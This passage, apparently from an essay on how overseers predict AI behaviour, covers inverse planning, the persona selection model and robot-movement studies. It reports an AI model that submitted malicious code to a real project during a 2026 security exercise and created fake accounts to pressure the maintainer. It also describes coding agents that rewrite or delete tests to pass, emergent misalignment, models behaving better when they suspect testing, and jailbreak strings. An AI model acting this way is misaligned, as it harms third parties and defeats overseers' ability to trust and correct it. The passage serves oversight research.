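Theory theorists also need to explain how knowledge of minds can produce a specific prediction. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give a mathematical account. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. An observer who sees only the actions has to work backwards, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

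P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the agent act. P(actions | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way in this situation. To calculate it, Baker and colleagues assume that agents are roughly efficient and choose each action a with probability proportional to exp(β × V(a)). V(a) is the value of the action, which is higher when reaching the goal that way is expected to take less effort. An agent with a high β nearly always takes the route that requires the least effort, while one with a low β often strays from it.

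Suppose the coding agent whose program fails a test wants either a working program or just a passing test, and the overseer gives these goals probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that wants a working program rewrites the test 10% of the time, and one that wants a passing test does so 70% of the time. After seeing one rewrite, the overseer multiplies each goal's probability by its rewriting rate, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.16, gives updated probabilities of 56% and 44%. To predict whether the agent will rewrite the test after the next failure, the overseer averages the two rewriting rates, weighted by these updated probabilities.

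| Rewrites seen in a row | Probability that it only wants a passing test | Predicted chance of a rewrite at the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 16% |
| 1 | 44% | 36% |
| 2 | 84% | 61% |

An overseer who pauses the agent whenever a rewrite seems more than 20% likely would let the first one happen and then step in.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 participants animated dots moving through simple mazes. They described the dots as intelligent aliens and asked which of three marked goals each was heading for. A model in which an alien occasionally changes its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers. But for a much simpler rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, the correlation was 0.96. The models differed most when an alien's latest steps were ambiguous and its earlier path was informative. For example,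 if an alien had gone around a wall and ignored a gap that led straight to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, which the simple rule failed to predict.

From early in life, people seem to expect others to act efficiently, even things with unfamiliar bodies. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months expected two-dimensional shapes on a screen to take an efficient path to a goal. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that researchers have long proposed that a key principle of intuitive psychology is the assumption that agents maximise rewards and minimise costs.

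These results fit the theory theory, but they don't rule out simulation. An observer could estimate P(actions | goal) by asking what they would do with that goal. Baker and colleagues suggest that people use the same kind of mechanism to plan their own actions and to infer other agents' goals. The mathematics describes what people infer, but not how they arrive at the probabilities. The difference matters for oversight because evidence about an agent can improve an overseer's stored knowledge of it, while the overseer's own planning stays much the same.

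### Missing goals and different costs

Inverse planning can mislead an observer who hasn't thought of the agent's real goal. Suppose the coding agent wants tests to run quickly and deletes a slow test that the program was passing. The overseer, who has considered only the original two goals, thinks an agent would delete the test once in 10,000 times if it wanted a working program and once in 100 times if it wanted a passing test. The calculation gives a 92% probability that the agent just wants a passing test. The overseer then expects it to leave passing tests alone, but it deletes the next slow one.

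The result is so confident because Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list. A more careful overseer would notice that the deletion was very unlikely under either goal, with an overall chance of about 1 in 900, and would look for a third explanation. The simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested had a similar problem. It gave an alien one fixed goal and no stops along the way, so it treated detours as random noise. Its predictions of an alien's later routes had essentially no correlation with people's predictions.

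The inference can also go wrong when an agent avoids something the observer doesn't expect it to avoid. Suppose a warehouse robot goes around a wall that has a gap leading straight to shelf B. An observer who thought the robot equally likely to be heading for shelf A or shelf B might estimate that it would go around 80% of the time on its way to A but only 10% of the time on its way to B. The observer would then be 89% sure that it was heading for A. But if the robot avoids narrow gaps because it might scrape the sides, it may be just as likely to go around the wall when heading for B, and the observer's estimate for A should have stayed at 50%.

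Overseers have many chances to make this mistake with coding agents. A person who opened 300 files before changing any code would probably be looking for something, because reading takes time and effort. If an agent reads quickly, overseers may learn very little about its goals from seeing it open 300 files.

### Switching between methods

Saxe suggests that people may combine the two methods. Knowledge of minds could help an observer choose the right pretend inputs and correct the simulation's output. This would explain the errors described above, but it would give up much of the simplicity that made simulation attractive, because the observer would also need a theory of minds.

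People may also switch methods depending on whom they are predicting. Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people project their own attitudes onto those who seem similar to them and use stereotypes for those who seem different. In his experiments, people guessing someone's thoughts relied more on their own views and less on stereotypes of the person's group when they felt generally similar to that person.

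In 2006, Jason Mitchell, Neil Macrae and Mahzarin Banaji found a related difference in the brain. They scanned participants who were judging the likely opinions of two strangers, one liberal and one conservative. A lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is also active when people think about themselves, responded more to the stranger whose politics were closer to the participant's own. An upper part responded more to the other stranger. This fits the idea that people use themselves as a model for similar others, but the evidence is indirect because the same brain region can serve several purposes.

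Neither study involved machines. If the pattern extends to AI, an overseer's method will depend on how human the system seems, which may have little to do with how human its policy is. A chatbot that writes warmly and fluently would encourage overseers to project their own thinking onto it, even on tasks where it chooses very differently from a person. An industrial robot would remind overseers of stereotypes about machines, such as that they are literal and consistent, and relying on these could mislead them just as much. Changing how a system presents itself might then change its overseers' mistakes, even if its behavior stayed the same.

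### Familiarity as the cure

If people predict mainly from learned knowledge, a non-humanlike policy is hard to predict because it is unfamiliar. For example, athletes may find left-handed opponents hard to predict only because they meet so few of them. If so, overseers should get better at predicting a system as they watch it and find out whether their predictions were right.

Baker and colleagues tested something close to this with 23 people. Participants watched an alien take a path to its goal, then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. They did this up to four times, with all the earlier paths still on the screen. When the alien kept making a detour through the same spot from different starting points, people became increasingly confident that it would do so again. They learned this without anyone explaining why the spot mattered. But the maze was small,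 and they had only two routes to choose from, one of which included the detour.

How quickly an overseer learns depends on what they expected at the start. In the coding example, an overseer who initially gave the passing-test goal a probability of 1 in 1,000 would have to see four rewrites in a row before thinking it more likely than not. One who had ruled out the goal would never learn it. Overseers who draw on their knowledge of people may start out badly wrong because, as Saxe notes, people generally expect others to reason more logically than they actually do.

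The policy also has to stay the same for learned knowledge to apply. Between conditions, the researchers told participants that they were about to see a new alien and should not rely on what they had learned about earlier ones. Overseers may face a similar change without warning when an AI company replaces a model with a new version. Even if the policy stays the same, overseers who have seen it only in ordinary situations may not know what it does in unusual ones, and they can't fully separate an agent's goals from its way of pursuing them by observing behaviour alone.

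Overseers need a lot of experience to discover an agent's rare actions. If an agent does something harmful in one task out of every 1,000, an overseer would have to watch about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Overseers also need to see what happens after an action. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands all day without checking their effects gets little feedback.

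## The case that AI assistants are human-like enough to simulate

People who start supervising a new AI system have little experience with it, but they have a lifetime's experience with people. If the system acts much as some person would, they can use that experience to predict its behavior by asking what a person would do. The third step of the argument, that some AI policies differ from human ones in ways that matter, would then be wrong for the chatbots and coding agents that most overseers now supervise.

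Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a detailed case for this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from the two stages in which companies train AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude.

1. In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues, using a vast collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. Predicting text about people requires some model of people. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to imitate *personas*.
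2. In *post-training*, the company has the model write one side of many conversations, the part of "the Assistant", and adjusts it to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. On the persona selection model, this doesn't create a new kind of agent. It selects one of the characters that the model can already imitate and refines it.

If this is right, an overseer can ask what sort of person would act as the assistant just did, and expect the assistant to do whatever else that person would do. This is different from asking "What would I do?" An honest programmer can imagine being a colleague who cuts corners, since Goldman's procedure allows such pretend inputs, or can remember how corner-cutting colleagues have behaved. The persona selection model is therefore compatible with both accounts of how people predict each other. It implies that either method should work on an assistant,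 because people already know how to imagine or recognise the assistant's character.

### How narrow training spreads

Some evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to misbehave in one small way. A model trained to answer simple programming requests with insecure code also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a more harmless case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

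A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to wish people harm, even though insecure code has no obvious connection with taking over the world. Marks and colleagues propose that each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence could add up. In an invented example, the model starts out treating the Assistant as helpful with probability 98% and malicious with probability 2%. A helpful person would slip a security hole into a program 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50%. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, either would supply it 90% of the time.

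| Insecure programs in training | Probability of "malicious" if nobody asked for them | Probability of "malicious" if the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 51% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |

The last column matches what researchers found when they rewrote the training prompts to request insecure code. The model learned from essentially the same programs but did not become broadly misaligned. If training had only taught it a habit of producing harmful output, changing the prompts should have made little difference. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They consider the view that training consists only of such updating somewhat too strong for the evidence.

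Descriptions of a character can also change a model's behaviour without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

These results support the theory, but they are weaker evidence that overseers can foresee what an assistant will do. Marks and colleagues themselves call the spread of bad behavior from training on insecure code surprising. Asking what sort of person would write such code helps explain the result afterwards, but an overseer would have to ask beforehand and think of the right person. That person might be malicious, but might also be careless or badly taught, and an overseer who pictured a careless programmer would have little reason to expect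 the assistant to express a wish to rule the world.

### Human-like talk and shared representations

AI assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which ran a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's purchases in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The persona selection model easily explains such remarks, since most characters in the training text are people. But the second model could not have made the delivery, and human-like remarks help an overseer predict what an assistant will do only if the assistant also acts like a human.

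Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example. It sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. People also tend to make bad decisions when they panic, so someone watching the game could have used its expressions of panic to predict mistakes.

Not every persona is human, however. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal that it should be careful not to reveal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a familiar goal of dangerous AI systems in stories and thought experiments. Overseers would not have guessed this by imagining their own secret ambitions, though they might have if they knew the stories.

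Wang and colleagues also looked inside versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found an internal feature, which they named the "toxic persona", that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training that caused the misalignment strengthened a character type the model had already learned.

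In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied how early such representations form, using published snapshots of OLMo-3-7B from throughout its training. At each snapshot, they compared the model's internal activity when it wrote as an evil character and as a harmless one. The average difference gave them a "persona vector", which they could add to the model's activity to make its writing more evil. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour. The vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and early ones still worked on the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) describes a similar pattern for emotions, which researchers could detect in models' internal activity equally well before and after post-training.

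This is good evidence that post-training builds on characters from pre-training, at least in fairly small models. But an overseer can't use it to predict which character will control the model's behavior when a test fails, or how that character will act. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may find representations inherited from pre-training easier to interpret than new ones. If so, the parts of a model that nobody yet understands may also be the least human-like.

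### Strange mistakes

Marks and colleagues list several behaviours that seem to count against their theory. Models that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned correctly that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and corrected itself. Zou and colleagues used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, whereas reading such a string wouldn't make an ordinary person more willing to help with a crime.

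They explain this by comparing the model to an author with limited skill. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the correct temperature. Similarly, the model may be trying to portray a competent, well-meaning Assistant and failing. On this view, the theory predicts human-like intentions, but the model's abilities limit how well it carries them out.

That may be true, but an overseer has to predict what the assistant does, whatever it was trying to do. Even under this explanation, an assistant's pattern of easy and hard tasks can be quite unlike a person's. The explanation also has the problem that Stich and Nichols found with appeals to wrong inputs. If supporters can attribute any strange action to poor execution, strange actions can't count against the theory unless supporters say in advance which ones would.

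### Whether anything lies behind the persona

Even a perfect understanding of the Assistant's character might not be enough to predict the system. Marks and colleagues leave this question open and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the language model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue goals of its own. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

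Between these extremes, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that selects which persona to use. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A company trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so neither character lies, although the system as a whole deceives its users. An overseer who simulated whichever character was speaking would not detect the deception.

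One experiment suggests that an assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own part of a conversation. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether to ask a question about dice (heads) or request a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Either a shoggoth with its own preferences or an Assistant whose traits had spread to everything the model writes could explain the difference. In both cases, post-training also changed how the model writes the user's side of the conversation.

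### The reply that the systems are alien underneath

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against sorting minds into human and mechanical ones. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996. Kasparov was stunned when the computer sacrificed a pawn, and called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had assumed that a computer couldn't see the long-term point of such a sacrifice. Deep Blue had no human-like feel for the position, they explain, and found the move by searching through enormous numbers of possibilities.

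The Deep Blue example shows that human-like behaviour can come from a very different process, and may therefore stop being human-like when the situation changes. But IBM did not build Deep Blue out of a model of people, whereas researchers have found evidence inside language models that the Assistant shares representations with human characters. Kasparov's surprise is a reason to distrust the vending-machine blazer as evidence, but a much weaker reason to distrust the persona vectors.

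*Taking the AI's Perspective*, also on the book's website, describes how hard it is to set human preferences aside. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some cannibalised larvae, whereas a person might have expected them to evolve restraint and eat less.

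Yudkowsky and Soares find the same error in an argument by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber expected that an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations would value humans, because humans produce science and art. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could find far more simple explanations by building devices that turn a simple number into complicated data and then reveal the number. They recommend asking how one would achieve a goal as fully as possible if one cared about nothing else. This is itself a kind of simulation with altered desires, and they think it is mainly useful for ruling out overly pleasant predictions.

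In both examples, the process optimises for a single target and has no human behaviour to copy. An assistant is first trained on human text, so the comparison to assistants becomes stronger only as later training rewards results regardless of how a person would have achieved them.

The philosopher Brittney Currie objects to perspective-taking for a different reason. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) argues that GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, has no point of view to take up. Currie considers three accounts of empathy, in which people share another agent's emotions, understand what it values, or understand its beliefs, and argues that GPT-4o has no emotions, values, or beliefs. For example, to understand Sarah, an activist deciding whether to leave her coastal town for law school, one must grasp what that particular community means to her, and Currie argues that nothing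 matters to GPT-4o in this way.

An overseer doesn't need this kind of empathy if pretending that the system has preferences gives the right predictions. Currie also accepts that readers can take the perspective of characters in novels, who don't exist, because authors give them traits and desires. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant is much like such a character. Currie's argument would be a more serious problem for simulation if assistants had no consistent preferences, because no set of pretend desires would then predict their behavior from one conversation to the next. The coin-flip experiment suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least, has something that functions as a consistent preference.

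### What reinforcement learning changes

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Programs trained this way, starting with no knowledge of human play, have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, so the method can produce capable agents without any persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would leave more room for such agency in language models. They also report that companies expanded post-training a great deal in 2025 and that they did not find their own theory any less useful for predicting how assistants behave, though this is an informal impression from people who work with the systems every day.

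Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability that various language models gave each response. In almost every comparison, a model predicted people less well after post-training than before. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These differences are small, but among instruction-following models from the Chinese Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the models that had not yet been post-trained became better at predicting people with each generation.

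Part of the gap may not harm oversight. Reasoning showed one of the largest gaps, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites common human biases. An overseer who works through a problem carefully could still reach the same answer as the assistant. Making fewer mistakes than most people doesn't by itself make a policy non-humanlike.

Greater consistency can't explain the whole gap, though. If post-trained models only gave the most common human answer more often, their best guesses would have matched people's choices at least as well as before, but they matched less well. The experiments also combine reinforcement learning with other kinds of post-training, so they don't show how much each contributes. The effect seems to depend on what the training rewards, since Centaur, a model that researchers trained further on human responses from earlier experiments,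 became better at predicting people, even on new tasks.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning only slightly changed the effect of persona vectors in OLMo-3. Most of the suppression of bad traits came from an earlier stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers are much less sensitive to instructions to adopt a persona than models trained by imitation. This kind of reinforcement learning may fix one character in place, which would make the assistant easier to predict. Or it may make problem-solving depend less on character, in which case knowing the character would be less useful to an overseer. These results don't show which is true.

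### An assistant that called an attack harmful and carried it out

An incident in July 2026 is a harder test than questionnaires. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

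During the attack, the model's written reasoning treated the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation without internet access. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers gave the model a summary with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

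After about four additions, the model's answers usually described an attack as harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

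In some ways this looks very human. Most of Milgram's participants also went on giving shocks to the end, although students had expected that almost nobody would. Järviniemi and colleagues also found signs of what they call "motivated reasoning". Most people have seen this in someone so determined to finish a job that they explain away every reason to stop. When Mythos 5 was asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but a human programmer who used such a tool would have had the same file.

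The model's indifference to growing evidence has a less obvious human parallel. At least some people would probably give up the attack after learning in 16 ways that the target was real. But without a human comparison group, nobody knows how many would continue under similar pressure to succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the model may adopt a slightly different persona when it works on a task than when it answers questions. They suspect training that favours finishing the task contributed, but their evidence is indirect.

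An overseer could miss the attack even if the behaviour is entirely human. Milgram's students were humans predicting other humans, and they still failed. An overseer who calmly imagines being a helpful assistant is likewise simulating someone who isn't in the middle of a frustrating task. Asking the assistant would have given the same false reassurance, and reading its reasoning might have too.

An overseer who imagines a helpful assistant would also make the same forecast for every model that presents itself as one, but the models behaved very differently. In 100 simulated scenarios that AISI designed around similar exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with zero to 32% for seven other models. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Anthropic's newer models mostly cited harm or the limits of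 the task. An overseer who knew this could expect Mythos 5 to attack more often where the obstacles were smaller. The newer Anthropic models' low rates are harder to rely on, because these models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. People also tend to behave better when they think someone is checking, so an overseer could foresee this particular change in behaviour by imagining being in the model's place.

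## Whether predicting a movement depends on being able to make it

When an overseer fails to foresee what an AI assistant will do, it is hard to tell whether they simulated the wrong person or knew too little. Movements make better test cases than choices because researchers can establish what an observer's body is able to do. If people predict movements by using their own motor system, they should have trouble predicting movements they cannot make. Most people should then have trouble predicting an industrial robot that moves in ways no human arm can, and a person born without arms should have trouble predicting how someone else reaches for a cup.

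### Moving one arm while watching another

Researchers often look for motor simulation by measuring *motor interference*, which occurs when watching someone else's movement disturbs a different movement of one's own. In *An interference effect of observed biological movement on action* (Kilner, Paulignan and Blakemore, 2003), people moved an arm while watching either another person or a robot arm. The movement they watched was either the same as their own or different, such as up and down when theirs was side to side. People's own movements became less steady when they watched a person make a different movement, but there was no detectable effect when the robot arm did so.

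This suggested that the human motor system responds only to humans, but the robot arm differed from a person in several ways at once. Thierry Chaminade and colleagues repeated the experiment with DB, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, recount that DB interfered with people's movements, though less than a person did, and that the interference disappeared when a cloth hid the robot's body. According to Sahaï and colleagues, DB interfered only when its motion was human-like.

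*Moving Just Like You* (Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues, 2012) tested which kind of resemblance matters. In the experiment, 22 students swung their right arm about 50 cm, horizontally or vertically, while watching a video of a man or of an industrial robot arm mounted on a workbench. The robot sped up and slowed down smoothly, much as a human arm does, and the man's hand was painted silver to look more like the robot's gripper. Watching the man interfered with the students' own movements, but watching the robot arm didn't.

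The researchers then rotated the video of the robot 90 degrees, so that its joints were arranged like those of a human arm. Ten of the students watched this version, and now the robot caused interference too, although it was still a bare metal arm with no head or body. In an earlier experiment, the same research group had found interference from JAST, a humanoid robot with two arms of this type under a plastic shirt. Kupferberg and colleagues conclude that interference depends on whether the robot's joints correspond to the observer's own. This might also explain the cloth result, since a cloth over the body could make it harder to see how the arm is attached. But the sample was only ten people, all of whom had watched the unrotated arm first.

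Even when a robot has a human-like arm, people may not copy its speed if the arm speeds up and slows down in a way no human arm does. Bisio, Sciutti and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction*, measured whether people unintentionally copy the speed of a movement they have just seen. One group watched a woman and another watched iCub, a robot about the size of a small child, move a hand or put a toy octopus into a toy fishpond. The participants then did the same. Both groups moved faster after seeing fast movements and slower after seeing slow ones, even when the hand they watched followed a jerky, angular path. The effect disappeared when iCub reached full speed almost at once, held it for at least a second and then braked hard, which no human arm does.

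| What people watched | How it moved | Effect on their own movement |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Kilner and colleagues) | Different direction from the observer's arm | None detected |
| DB, a humanoid robot | Human-like motion | Interference, weaker than from a person |
| DB with its body under a cloth | Different direction from the observer's arm | None |
| Industrial arm on a bench (Kupferberg and colleagues) | Smooth speed, joints unlike a human arm's | None detected |
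| The same arm in a rotated video | Smooth speed, joints like a human arm's | Interference |
| iCub (Bisio and colleagues) | Human speed profile | People copied its speed |
| iCub | Non-human speed profile | None |

These results fit the idea that observers translate what they see into movements of their own, and that the translation fails when the joints or speeds don't match theirs. But experience can change what counts as a match. In other experiments that Wykowska and colleagues review, people opened or closed a hand when they saw a human hand or a robotic claw open or close. They were slower when the movement they saw was the opposite of the one they had to make, and this effect was larger for the human hand. After people had repeatedly made the same movement as the claw, the effect was no longer larger for the human hand. So the connection between seeing a movement and making it may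 depend less on whether the other agent is human than on how often people have seen and made the movement together.

### Stronger brain responses to robot-like dancing

Researchers have also looked for simulation in the *action observation network*, a set of brain regions that become active when people watch others act. Some of these regions correspond to those where Rizzolatti's team found mirror neurons in monkeys. Press (2011), in *Action observation and robotic agents*, describes the network as biologically tuned, meaning it responds more to human than to non-human movement.

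The evidence for this was already mixed. An early brain-scanning study found a premotor response to a human hand grasping an object but not to a robotic one. A later study by Valeria Gazzola and colleagues found similar responses to both. Gazzola's team suspected that the earlier participants had become used to the robot after watching it repeat the same action. When her team showed one robotic action five times in a row, the response disappeared, but it returned when they showed five different actions.

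Cross, Liepelt and colleagues (2011), in *Robotic movement preferentially engages the action observation network*, scanned 22 people while they watched silent videos of a professional breakdancer. In some videos he danced naturally, and in others he "danced the robot", moving stiffly and one limb at a time. The premotor and parietal parts of the network responded more to the robotic dancing, which is the opposite of what Press's description would suggest.

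This could have been a reaction to how odd it looks for a human to move like a machine. Cross and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 23 new participants, in which a Lego figure performed the same dances. They matched its limbs to the dancer's in every frame of video. The network again responded more to the robotic style, for both the human and the Lego figure.

One possible explanation is prediction error. If the network constantly predicts how a movement will continue, it may have more to correct when the movement is unfamiliar. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* makes a similar suggestion about visual areas, which respond more to humanoid robots than to people. This stronger response looks more like an error signal than the result of matching what people see to a stored template, because a poor match should produce a weaker response.

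In both experiments, a human had performed the robotic dance, so a human body could do it. None of the participants reported having tried it, so it was outside their usual repertoire, but it was also unfamiliar to watch. The same is true of the movement in a more recent experiment by Kitamura, Ishikura and Kamibayashi (2025), in *Observing walking with asymmetric treadmill belt speeds induces stronger activation*. The network responded more when people watched someone walk on a treadmill whose left and right belts ran at different speeds than when they watched normal walking.

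Other studies have found stronger brain responses in dancers watching moves they can perform themselves. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, suggests that the brain network involved may respond most to movements that are extremely familiar or extremely unfamiliar. If so, a strong response could mean that simulation is working well or that predictions are failing, and an overseer's employer couldn't tell which from a brain scan alone.

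### Why these measures don't show accurate prediction

Motor interference is similarly limited, because it shows that watching a movement affects the observer's own movement, not that the observer knows what will happen next. People can say where a windscreen wiper will be in half a second without feeling their arm pulled along by it. It is also doubtful that watching a matching movement helps the observer's own movement. In the experiment by Kupferberg and colleagues, people were no steadier when they watched a person make the same movement than when they watched nobody.

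Avenanti, Candidi and Urgesi (2013), in *Vicarious motor activation during action perception*, argue that researchers can't tell what activity in motor areas is for just by observing it. They have to disrupt these areas, or study people in whom they are damaged, and see whether perception gets worse. Elsner and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt motor areas, which slowed people's anticipatory glances. But motor areas are connected to visual areas, so stimulating motor areas may also disturb visual ones.

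The most direct way to test prediction is to ask people what will happen next and count how often they are right. In *Online prediction of others' actions* (Stapel, Hunnius and Bekkering, 2012), people watched an actor take several steps and then predicted how the action would continue. They were most accurate when the surroundings limited what the actor could do and the actor was heading for an object. The researchers then moved or hid the object in the video, and the results suggested that people had relied mainly on subtle cues in the actor's movement.

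People should find a robot's movement harder to predict if it lacks such cues. Abel, Buccino and Binkofski (2024), in *Perception of robotic actions and the influence of gender*, cite an experiment in which people predicted the target of a movement better when the movement was human-like. *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction* describes a related experiment in which robots handed objects to people. With both an industrial arm and a humanoid robot, people reacted faster when the robot's speed rose and fell smoothly than when it jumped to a constant speed and stopped abruptly.

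Simulation could explain this result, but so could the information in the movement itself. Smooth human reaches roughly follow a *minimum-jerk* profile, which makes changes in acceleration as gentle as possible. For a straight movement of length D that takes time T, the distance covered by time t is

x(t) = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T.

The hand moves fastest halfway through the movement, at s = 1/2, where x = D/2. Suppose it reaches its top speed after 20 cm. An observer who knows that such movements are symmetrical can double this distance and, with half the movement still to come, expect the hand to stop at 40 cm.

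Now suppose a robot accelerates to 50 cm per second in a tenth of a second, stays at that speed, and then brakes in another tenth of a second, covering 2.5 cm as it does. A 30 cm movement looks the same as a 40 cm movement until the robot starts to brake at 27.5 cm, so the observer can't know where it will stop until more than nine tenths of the movement is over. A computer with a camera, and no arm to simulate the movement with, would have the same problem.

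The handover experiment contains evidence against this explanation too. If people were only using information from the movement, the robot's appearance shouldn't have mattered. But Sahaï and colleagues report that people reacted faster to a humanoid robot than to an industrial one, and tended to react faster to a humanoid with robotic motion than to an industrial arm with human-like motion. People may have been more willing to engage with a robot that looked human, or more cautious about reaching towards an industrial one, and we can't tell from reaction times whether they hesitated or predicted poorly.

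The experiment also gives reason to doubt that familiarity will quickly solve the problem. People's reactions to the abrupt movements didn't get faster over repeated handovers, which suggests that they weren't learning where the robot would stop. Overseers might need longer experience or explicit instruction, such as being told that the robot always stops at one of three marked positions.

Alessandra Sciutti and colleagues had people guess the weight of an object from watching someone lift it. The object always looked the same but weighed between 100 and 400 g. People judged its weight as accurately from watching the robot iCub as from watching a human when the robot's movement changed with weight as a person's does, and less accurately when it didn't. Sahaï and colleagues take this as evidence that observers simulate the lift with their own motor system. But people have spent their lives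 watching others lift things, so they could have learned how a heavy lift looks without simulating it.

Human-like motion therefore seems to make robots easier to predict, but these experiments can't separate what people can do from what they have seen.

### People born without arms

People born without arms have seen others use their arms all their lives but have never been able to do so themselves. Studying them can therefore separate the effects of visual and motor experience, which robot experiments can't do.

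In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that five such people recognised arm actions as well as anyone else. They could also judge an actor's state of mind or the most likely outcome of an action from fine details of the movement. The second result matters more for overseers, because judging an action's outcome is much closer to prediction than recognising the action is.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, added three more people born without arms and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. Participants saw a clip of each action lasting a third of a second, followed by 13 increasingly long versions, and after each clip they said what she was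 doing. If recognising the actions relied on simulating them, the people born without arms should have needed longer clips. They recognised the actions after a median of 4.3 clips, compared with 4.7 for the others. The data were about six times more likely if the people born without arms were at least as good as the others than if they were worse.

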